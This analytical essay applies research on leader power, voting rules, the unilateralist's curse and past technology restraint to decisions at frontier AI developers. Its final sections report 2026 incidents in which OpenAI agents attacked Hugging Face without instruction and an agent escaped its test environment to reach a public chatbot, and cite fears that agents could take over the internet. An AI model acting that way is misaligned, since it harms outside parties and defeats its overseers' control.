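Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari also worried that earlier methods had not ruled out chance. They estimate that chief executives explain only around 2 per cent of the variation in stock returns, according to Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021). That figure probably understates how much chief executives matter. If investors expect a chief executive to do brilliantly, the share price is already high, and brilliant results then bring only an ordinary return.

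### Powerful chief executives and the spread of results

Powerful leaders can greatly change their companies without changing average performance across companies, because the gains some produce can offset the losses others cause. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) therefore examines how widely results vary.

One study covered 336 large American firms from 1992 to 1999. It classed a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the company, was the only manager on the board, or also held the other top titles. Its hypothesis was that a chief executive who has to persuade colleagues will end up with compromises, which are seldom brilliant or disastrous.

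The results fitted this. After allowing for market movements, the standard deviation of average monthly returns was 1.4 per cent among the fifth of firms with the most powerful chief executives, compared with 0.7 per cent among the fifth with the least powerful. The first group included both the best and the worst performers. Founders made the most consistent difference, and returns at the companies they ran were about 22 per cent more volatile over time. In industries that leave managers little freedom, such as petroleum, the chief executive's power had virtually no effect on the spread of returns.

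Cause and effect could run the other way if companies give their chief executives more power after a crisis or a major success. Adams and her colleagues found that a chief executive becoming the only manager on the board tended to precede extreme results, and that extreme results did not lead to this change. They also compared firms by whether their founders had died, since a dead founder can't run a company, and by how many founders they had started with. These comparisons gave an even larger effect.

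Adams and colleagues found no evidence that firms with powerful chief executives did worse on average, and firms run by founders did somewhat better on some measures. These results support the case for founder control, but the sample includes only companies that were among America's 500 largest in 1998, so it leaves out firms that a powerful chief executive had ruined before then. Performance under powerful chief executives may therefore be lower on average, and vary more, than the study found.

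More recent work by Jiaqi Zheng of Oxford's Saïd Business School offers another argument for powerful chief executives. Zheng finds that in uncertain times they are less likely to lose their jobs and perform better, without being paid more. This may be because they can act quickly. Developers of advanced AI also face uncertainty, but Zheng's results concern what is good for a company, and a quick decision can benefit a company while putting other people at risk.

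### Leaders who skip the usual selection

How leaders get the job may matter as much as how much power they have. In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda argued that most organisations filter their leaders. Party elders or directors watch candidates for years and reject those who seem odd or risky. The people who get through are competent and fairly similar, so it makes little difference which of them wins. But selectors can't reliably tell which unusual candidates would be brilliant and which would be disastrous, so they reject both. Mukunda expects leaders who bypass this process to be either very good or very bad more often.

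Mukunda tested the idea on American presidents, dividing them by how long they had spent in senior political posts and comparing the two groups in historians' rankings. The less experienced presidents were more common at both the top and the bottom. Abraham Lincoln, who is usually at or near the top, had served a single term in Congress. William Seward, a senator and former governor of New York, was the favourite for the Republican nomination in 1860. As Lincoln's secretary of state, Seward urged him to give up Fort Sumter, where the Civil War began. Mukunda thinks a President Seward would have handled the crisis very differently.

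The theory gives another explanation for the contrast between autocracies and democracies. Perhaps the death of a democratic leader makes no difference because the successor has passed through the same filter and is similar. Jones and Olken found a hint of this among autocrats. Those who had seized power in a coup seemed to affect growth more than those who had been elected or chosen by a ruling party, though the result was inconclusive.

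The evidence from presidents is also thin. There have been fewer than 50 of them, and historians may be as quick as voters to give them credit for good luck. A party may also be more likely to pick an outsider in a crisis, when results will be extreme whoever is in charge. A long political career doesn't guarantee success either. James Buchanan, Lincoln's predecessor, had been a senator, an ambassador and secretary of state, but historians usually rank him among the worst presidents.

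Founders, for example, skip the filter because they get the top job by starting the company. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all helped found the companies they run. Among the five leading frontier developers, only Google is run by someone who didn't help found it. Investors and competitors later filter out founders who fail at business, but a founder could succeed commercially while being dangerously wrong about safety.

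### What a charismatic speech can do

None of these studies isolates charisma. A founder may have more influence than a hired manager because of votes, knowledge or long friendships, without being inspiring. To find out what charisma adds, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, hired temporary workers to prepare envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign. The same trained actor gave some workers an ordinary motivational speech and others a charismatic one with the same content and about the same length. The charismatic speech had more of the techniques that psychologists associate with charismatic leaders, including metaphors, rhetorical questions, stories and an animated voice.

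Workers who heard the charismatic speech prepared about 17 per cent more envelopes than those who heard the ordinary one, with no loss of quality. In a third group, which heard the ordinary speech, extra pay for higher output raised output by about 20 per cent. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, but the speech reduced the cost per letter by about 15 per cent, excluding the cost of the speech itself, while the extra pay did not.

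The effect depended on the setting. In the laboratory, Antonakis and colleagues showed people a video of one of the two speeches before they played ten rounds of a four-player game in which each could contribute to a common fund. Those who watched the charismatic version alone contributed only slightly more, while those who watched it together contributed about 19 per cent more. Groups that had watched together seemed better at keeping up their contributions as the game went on, and the difference did not come mainly from what they expected the others to do.

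This is the strongest evidence that charisma itself has an effect, because the speeches were assigned at random. But the experiment measured effort on a short task that somebody else had chosen. An actor who knew nothing about the work had much the same effect as a pay rise, which supports the earlier worry that charisma has little to do with judgement.

### When a star scientist dies

Growth, returns and envelopes measure how much gets done, but steering a technology also means choosing what gets done. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes much closer to measuring that choice. It tests the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and uses software that groups papers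 by content to define the small fields in which each had worked. It then compares what happened in 3,076 of these fields with about 31,000 similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived.

After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the star's field. Everyone else published about 9 per cent more, which made up for the loss within five years. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the field's main problems, but drew on more recent ideas and were less likely to build on the star's work. The number of non-collaborators' papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent showed an even larger rise, of about 38 per cent.

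Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. The stars had apparently not kept them out on purpose. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that judge grant applications at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three had edited journals. The effect was larger where the star had been especially eminent. In some fields, the star's collaborators could still discourage newcomers after the star died.

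The stars' presence had influenced which ideas people pursued and who pursued them, but measuring only output would have missed this, because the total number of papers hardly changed. The result is mixed for admirers of great leaders, because part of the stars' influence was to keep a field on its old course. It doesn't fully support determinists either. Other people eventually filled the gap, as the lists of simultaneous discoveries would suggest, but they took the field in a new direction.

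Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", where a few large teams need very expensive equipment, a description that fits frontier AI quite well. When a famous biologist dies, an outsider can enter the field with a modest grant, but nobody could replace the head of a frontier AI developer by setting up a small rival laboratory. Losing such a person might therefore open the field less and leave more for the company's board to decide.

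### Spread and average when a mistake is final

The studies of countries and companies compare an organisation under one leader with the same organisation under another, or with similar organisations. They don't measure how much a leader changes a technology that has several developers. A leader can change a company a great deal without changing the technology much, as Amodei's limited control over the pace of the field suggests.

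In a single organisation's own decisions, powerful and unfiltered leaders seem to widen the range of results without clearly making them worse on average. Whether that is desirable depends on who bears the losses. An investor with shares in 50 companies can lose no more than the amount invested in each, and one large success can make up for many failures, so the investor may reasonably prefer bold founders to careful committees.

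Figures from Adams and her colleagues illustrate how much more common extreme results could be under powerful chief executives. Suppose that average monthly returns follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.4 per cent under powerful chief executives and 0.7 per cent under weak ones. About 16 per cent of the first group would then fall at least 1.4 points below average, seven times the 2 per cent in the second. Results at least 2.1 points below average would be about 50 times as common in the first group. Doubling the spread increases the frequency of the rarest results most, whether good or bad.

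Extremely good results can make up for extremely bad ones in business, but not when a technology can cause an irreversible catastrophe, because there may be no later success to offset it and the people who suffer may never have shared in the gains. The bell curve is only an illustration, and share prices don't measure catastrophes, but the reasoning doesn't depend on exact figures. Someone who sees no difference in average results between a powerful leader and a constrained one should prefer the constrained one when the worst outcome is permanent.

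This preference would reverse if delay were the greater danger, for instance because a less careful rival was about to finish first. It also applies only to decisions that are hard to reverse. A founder who misjudges the price of a chatbot can change it next month, so a company loses little by letting one person decide. A second person's consent matters most for decisions like releasing the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy), because a release can't be undone.

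## How the rule for deciding changes errors and delay

Requiring a second person's consent prevents some mistakes but also blocks some beneficial projects. How often each happens depends on whether the decision rule requires agreement from one particular person, any one person, a majority or everyone. Basic probability theory is enough to compare these rules, and the differences are surprisingly large.

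### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic calculation in 1785. His jury theorem describes a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability p of voting correctly, and members err independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. In a group with an odd number of members n, the majority is right with probability

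P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the members are right.

If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of three, about 75 per cent in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote in a group of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, and the group would do better to let one member decide.

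Real voters seldom err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even a secret ballot doesn't make them independent, because people who have read the same misleading report tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases, and each member is then right 70 per cent of the time. In the other cases the evidence is misleading, and each member is right only 20 per cent of the time. Overall, each member is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority in a group of 11 is right 74 per cent of the time, almost as often as if the members erred independently. But a group of 101 reaches only about 80 per cent, and adding more people can't improve on that, because they would all see the same misleading evidence.

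Copying does more damage in small groups. The encyclopedia describes a model in which each member of a group copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose ten followers each copy the leader half the time, and all 11 people would be right 60 per cent of the time on their own. The majority is then right about 62 per cent of the time, less than two percentage points better than the leader alone. A charismatic chief executive with an admiring board may be in roughly this position.

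Adding weaker members can also make a group less accurate. If someone who is right 80 per cent of the time joined a majority vote with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the three together would be right only 74 per cent of the time. This is the best mathematical argument for letting an exceptional leader decide, though the group would have to know who that person is. Discussion can help by giving weaker members better information, and according to the encyclopedia, it usually improves people's judgement even though it makes their votes less independent.

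The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a safety test is sound. It can't help a group decide how much worse it is to lose a whole nation than a quarter of one, a question Dahl raised about nuclear strategy.

### Any approval, or every approval

Majority voting treats the two possible answers alike, but organisations that decide on projects often don't, because approving a bad project may do much more harm, or much less, than rejecting a good one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986) compares two ways of organising people who can make both mistakes.

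In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two bureaus, and the second reviews it only if the first approves it. In a polyarchy, two firms act independently, and a project that one rejects can go to the other. If each evaluator approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Suppose each evaluator approves 80 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones. The hierarchy then approves 64 per cent of good projects and 1 per cent of bad ones, while the polyarchy approves 96 per cent of good projects and 19 per cent of bad ones.

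The two systems treat a project differently only when the evaluators disagree about it, so the choice depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. In this example, 32 per cent of good projects and 18 per cent of bad ones get mixed reviews. If good and bad projects are equally common, the polyarchy does better unless a bad project loses more than about 1.8 times what a good one gains.

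Sah and Stiglitz then let the evaluators choose how strict to be. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its approvals and that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it demands stronger evidence than a bureau would. In one version of the model, this extra caution makes the polyarchy more profitable than the hierarchy when fewer than half of the available projects are good, the reverse of their result with fixed standards. This is a serious argument for markets, since most new ideas are presumably bad. But the firms in the model are cautious because they lose money on bad projects. A firm whose mistakes mainly hurt other people has much less reason to raise its standards.

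### Five judges

The same calculation works for a larger group. Suppose five judges independently consider a project, and each approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of the five is enough | 99.97% | 41% |
| At least three must agree (majority) | 94% | 0.9% |
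| At least four must agree | 74% | 0.05% |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.001% |

A majority vote makes fewer errors than a single judge on both good and bad projects. The remaining rules make fewer errors than a majority vote on one kind of project but more on the other. Letting any one judge approve a project accepts nearly every good one but also two in five bad ones. Requiring all five judges to approve rejects practically every bad project but also two-thirds of the good ones.

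The best voting rule depends on the stakes. If good and bad projects are equally likely, the "any one" rule beats the majority only when a good project gains more than about seven times what a bad one loses. Unanimity beats the majority only when a bad project loses more than about 72 times what a good one gains. But requiring four votes out of five beats the majority once the loss is about 25 times the gain, and it remains better than unanimity until the loss is about 910 times the gain.

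These thresholds fall if bad projects are more common. With nine bad projects for every good one, unanimity beats majority rule once the ratio reaches 8, and beats requiring four votes out of five once it reaches about 100. The ratio for a new chatbot feature is far below these thresholds, while the ratio for a release that might help someone start a pandemic could exceed all of them.

### How accurate a leader would have to be

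If good and bad projects are equally common, an average judge in this example is right 85 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five such judges is right about 97 per cent of the time. To do as well as the five, a single leader would have to make fewer than a quarter of the mistakes an average judge makes.

Admirers of strong leaders mostly have a harder case in mind, the visionary who goes ahead when everyone else objects. If exactly one of the five judges approves a project, it is about 51 times as likely to be bad as good. But the one who approves might be an exceptional leader, and the other four ordinary judges. If gains and losses are equal in size, the leader should overrule the others only if his or her approval is at least 410 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one, compared with 8 times for an ordinary judge. A leader who approves 80 per cent of good projects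 would have to approve no more than about one bad project in 500. Someone might become that good at choosing typefaces or acquisitions after many years of practice, but it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate such a record on decisions that have never come up before.

This standard applies only to leaders who ignore advice. A leader who consults the other judges and usually follows the majority gets nearly all the benefit of a vote if the judges answer truthfully, but the next leader may not consult them. Sah and Stiglitz also found, in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised.

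### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any member of a group can act alone. Even if everybody wants what is best for all, the person who acts will be the one with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value, and that estimate is usually too high.

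If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The main model in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" treats each person's estimate of a project's value as the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and about 58 per cent with five. The average opinion of a large group tends to be accurate, by Condorcet's theorem, but the curse arises because the project goes ahead if the highest estimate is favourable, and that estimate becomes less accurate as the group grows.

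People who know that the most optimistic person is the likeliest to act alone can correct for it without consulting anyone. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Someone who could act alone should likewise ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, two people should each act only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it to be above 1. Few people make such calculations, and an optimist may not know how many others have declined.

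A group can also agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member act, would remove the unilateralist's curse, because the decision would then depend on one estimate instead of the highest of several. In their simulation, this rule does almost as well as the careful calculation. The result supports having a single leader, but gives no reason to choose a charismatic one. A majority vote does better still. Until a group has agreed on a procedure, it can protect itself by waiting. In 1974, American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its dangers together. They agreed on guidelines the following February at a conference at Asilomar, in California.

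The obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who acted alone against their contemporaries' wishes. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether history would have gone better if everybody had deferred to the group. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. Both answers are speculative, but the objection is still weakest where one failure could be irreparable.

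The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and a good project may fail because that one member misjudged it. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has such a veto. They often use it to protect national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that honest disagreement about the common good would cause the same problem.

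### What agreement costs

A veto also takes time to overcome. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock account for this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which examines what rules people would choose if they did not know how the decisions would turn out. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm a person expects from others' decisions against his interests. These fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero when everyone must. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as the rule requires more people. The best rule for any kind of decision minimizes the sum of the two costs.

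The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise very steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, its supporters can ignore a member who demands too much and seek another's vote, but if it needs all 100, each member can hold out for most of the benefit. Some American towns let 20 per cent of nearby owners block an exception to land-use rules, and Buchanan and Tullock note that winning over four-fifths of the owners is much easier than winning over all of them.

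They also distinguish a rule under which anyone can act from a dictatorship. The two are easy to confuse because one person's decision is enough in both. If any resident of a town can order road repairs and charge them to all taxpayers, each will order repairs to his own street, and the town will spend far too much. Most taxpayers would be better off if a single commissioner were in charge of all the roads.

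Buchanan and Tullock write in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if we consider only the time and effort of reaching a decision, and they think this explains why people consider dictators efficient. But nobody who expects to disagree with the dictator on something important would choose dictatorship for that reason alone.

Buchanan and Tullock were mainly concerned with bargaining, but waiting can also reduce a project's value. Suppose the same five judges face good and bad projects that are equally common and equal in size. If organising a vote uses up more than about a quarter of a good project's value, one judge acting immediately does better than the majority. But if a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, a single judge does more harm than good on average, and waiting for the majority is better even if the delay destroys up to about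 90 per cent of a good project's value.

Letting one person decide makes sense in an emergency if waiting would lose most of the benefit of acting and the group could survive a mistake. Both conditions usually hold for a ship's captain in a storm. The first may hold for an American president considering a nuclear attack, but the second certainly does not.

Many emergencies call for stopping something, and a group without a single leader can do that quickly if any member can call a halt without waiting for a meeting. Sah and Stiglitz show that giving every member a veto produces the same decisions as requiring everyone's approval, so this rule is very good at stopping bad projects. But the most nervous member will sometimes stop a good one. If a majority can restart the work a few days later, the group loses only those days.

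### Shared blind spots and interested judges

The figures for the five judges assume that they err independently. Suppose that 5 per cent of bad projects look good to everyone, perhaps because a standard safety test misses the problem, and that the judges are independent about the rest. Each judge still approves 10 per cent of bad projects, but the majority now approves 5.1 per cent of them instead of 0.9 per cent, and unanimity approves 5 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent. Unanimity now adds almost no protection over majority rule, though it still rejects two-thirds of the good projects. The group would gain more from a different test, or from one judge who thinks differently, than from a stricter rule. The "any one" rule becomes safer, approving 28 per cent of bad projects instead of 41 per cent, because the judges' mistakes now fall more often on the same projects.

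Judges may also vote against their own beliefs. The encyclopedia describes a juror who thinks the defendant is guilty but reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight jurors are evenly split. In that case four of them believe he is innocent, which makes her doubt her own view, so she votes to acquit. If every juror reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all thought guilty. This reasoning is probably rare, and it assumes that the others vote honestly, which would be false if they all reasoned the same way.

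Self-interest is a more ordinary problem. If commercial pressure raised each judge's chance of approving a bad project from 10 to 60 per cent, a majority vote of five judges would approve 68 per cent of bad projects, compared with 60 per cent for a single judge. Voting tends to magnify bias when the voters have the same stake in the answer, so it matters a great deal whether a company's board includes anyone who doesn't profit from approving a project.

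The right rule also depends on how the harm from a bad decision compares with the benefit of a good one. For advanced AI, reasonable people disagree about whether the harm would be ten times the benefit or many thousands of times. They could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether to require three votes or five. Buchanan and Tullock's approach helps somewhat, because people can choose a strict rule for a whole class of dangerous decisions before anyone knows which company will want an exception.

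### Five companies, each with one person in charge

Competition among a few developers resembles distributed decision-making, since none of them controls the field. Spreading decisions over several centres, as Hayek and Ostrom recommended for other purposes, doesn't require the centres to agree before one of them acts. Sah and Stiglitz observed that large firms in a market often form a polyarchy even though each firm is a hierarchy inside. The five frontier developers fit that description. For a step that any of them can take alone, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model, one developer's approval is enough, even if the other four refuse.

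If each of the five companies had one decision-maker as accurate as the judges above, at least one company would take a bad step 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single company. Competition also reduces the caution that Sah and Stiglitz expected from firms, because a developer that expects a rival to go ahead anyway has less reason to refuse.

Better rules inside a company would still help, even when its competitors can act without it. If each company decided by a majority of five independent judges, the chance that any of the five companies took a bad step would fall from 41 to about 4 per cent. That is lower than for a single company under one leader, and at least one company would still take almost every good step. With the shared blind spot, the chance of a bad step would fall less, from about 28 to 6 per cent. The benefit to the world from one company's checks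 depends on whether the others adopt them too.

Restraint has the opposite problem, because a pause across the whole field works only if every developer joins, so any one of them can block it. If a pause were justified and each of five developers independently recognised this with probability 0.8, all five would join about a third of the time.

A vote among the developers would fix part of this, but Bostrom and colleagues point out a problem with limiting the vote to those able to act. Some people could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea, so leaving them out tilts the vote towards those who thought it was a good one. Anyone who declined to found or join a frontier developer because the technology seemed too dangerous would have no vote. The people who would bear the harm might also be left out. A law could include both groups and require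 one approval that binds every company in the country. But if other countries had no such law, the decision would pass to the most optimistic government.

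## Whether a technology's course can be changed

If any one developer can block a pause, determinists have good reason to expect dangerous technologies to spread to everyone who wants them. But people have tried before to slow, reshape or ban a technology that others could have kept developing. Three such attempts in the second half of the twentieth century had very different results, which bear on what AI companies have been trying to do since the summer of 2026.

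### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and France. South Africa secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had a reason to pick an alarming figure, so the gap between 25 and nine probably overstates how much anyone did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments that pursued these weapons and then stopped are better evidence. The security scholar Ariel Levite counted nearly 20 of them in *Never Say Never Again* (2002). Sweden, for example, researched a bomb for years before deciding in the 1960s that having one would do its security more harm than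 good.

The United States pushed several other countries into ending their nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea began its programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. American officials threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan ended its programme in 1988, after a senior nuclear engineer who had been informing for the Central Intelligence Agency fled to the United States and the US government insisted that Taiwan shut down a reactor.

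Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament. Many of the countries that signed also had an American or Soviet promise of protection, which gave them much of the security they might have wanted from a bomb of their own.

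Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons would have been harder if countries could make bombs without vast plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. But spotting such a plant is not enough to stop a weapons programme. American spy planes photographed Israel's reactor at Dimona during construction, and Kennedy pressed Israel hard to allow inspections, but his successors let the matter drop. Inspectors can also look in the wrong place, as they did in Iraq, which ran a secret programme alongside its declared sites until the Gulf War of 1991.

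The United States and the Soviet Union, the countries competing hardest, showed the least restraint in building nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986, to about 70,000, and nearly all of them were American or Soviet. This buildup supports the determinists' view, but the contest between the superpowers did not force Sweden or South Korea to build nuclear weapons too.

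### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 microbiologists halted some of their experiments, though no treaty or government required them to. The pause grew out of a telephone call in 1971, when Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected to an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg intended to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After the call, he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do this kind of work. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments the group considered most worrying, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

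As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause. At Asilomar the following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed to replace it with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. One of their most useful ideas was to do the experiments in bacteria too feeble to survive outside a laboratory, which would let scientists learn nearly everything they wanted to know at much lower risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health adopted similar rules, and laboratories that broke them could lose their NIH grants.

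Competition soon tested the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved materials.

The public had a say in one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 its city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, studied the question. The panel, a small example of what Dahl later hoped citizens could do, recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions.

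The pause and the rules changed how scientists did this research, and delayed some of it by months or a few years. They did not stop it, and few of the people at Asilomar wanted to. The organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. The early fears proved largely exaggerated, the rules became looser from the late 1970s, and insulin made by engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982.

### The ban on biological weapons

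In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons. He had practical reasons. Germs act slowly and unpredictably on a battlefield, the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and cheap biological weapons might help poorer enemies most. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

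The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

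Outsiders had some clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to renounce biological weapons, found this explanation plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, and Meselson's team then traced the deaths to the plant.

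Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had long believed the Americans were hiding a programme like his. He changed his mind after touring their disused facilities in 1991. Without inspections, Soviet leaders could cheat, and the people doing the work could tell themselves that the other side was cheating too.

### Why some restraint lasted

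Nixon's decision is a weak test of determinism because his advisers saw little military value in the weapons he gave up, and Dafoe's mechanism only spreads technologies that give a large advantage. Nuclear weapons are a much better test because they give their owners a great deal of security and influence, yet most of the countries that could have built them have not.

Restraint is easier when few groups can develop a technology, but it may matter more whether anyone has leverage over them. Hundreds of laboratories could have ignored Berg's letter, but most of those in the United States depended on the same funder. Only a few states had large biological weapons programmes, but nobody could make the Soviet Union close its own.

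How quickly others noticed a breach depended on how visible the activity was. A nuclear test registers on seismographs thousands of kilometres away, whereas a vessel that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. Biologists needed little inspection because they publish their discoveries and usually reveal how they made them.

People also gave up a technology more readily when they could get most of its benefits another way, such as through an ally's protection or a weakened strain of bacteria. But a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though, like the United States, it had nuclear weapons to deter attack. When one party could still gain by cheating, the others need a way to check that it is complying.

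Three famous cases can't establish a general law. The record is probably also skewed, because a technology that people quietly decided not to build leaves little for historians to study. But the nuclear case alone refutes the claim that competition always spreads a powerful technology to everyone able to build it.

### The pauses of 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, and by June it was offering to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker*. The newsletter's author thought Anthropic would never have to keep that promise, because some rival would always refuse.

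In July, an open letter called Pacing the Frontier drew 1,134 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts the letter among the calls that led up to OpenAI's later proposals. Also in July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had told them to.

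*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some of its training and moving resources to safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers at a staff meeting in September, and noted that the rivals might be hard to persuade. Meanwhile, demand for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Later that month, one of OpenAI's agents got out of its test environment and reached a public chatbot, and the company again stopped work on its most capable models.

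| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

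The figures for August come from an Axios report and from *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September. OpenAI's pauses followed breaches of its own security, so they resemble an airline grounding planes after an accident. Anthropic says its delay did not follow an incident. If so, the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company can slow down because of a danger it only expects.

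### What Amodei wanted the time for

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

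Two developments had changed his mind about the pace. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the research that produces better AI. The other development was the attack on Hugging Face, which he took as a warning to every company. He feared that a group of agents that behaved as badly but was more capable might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

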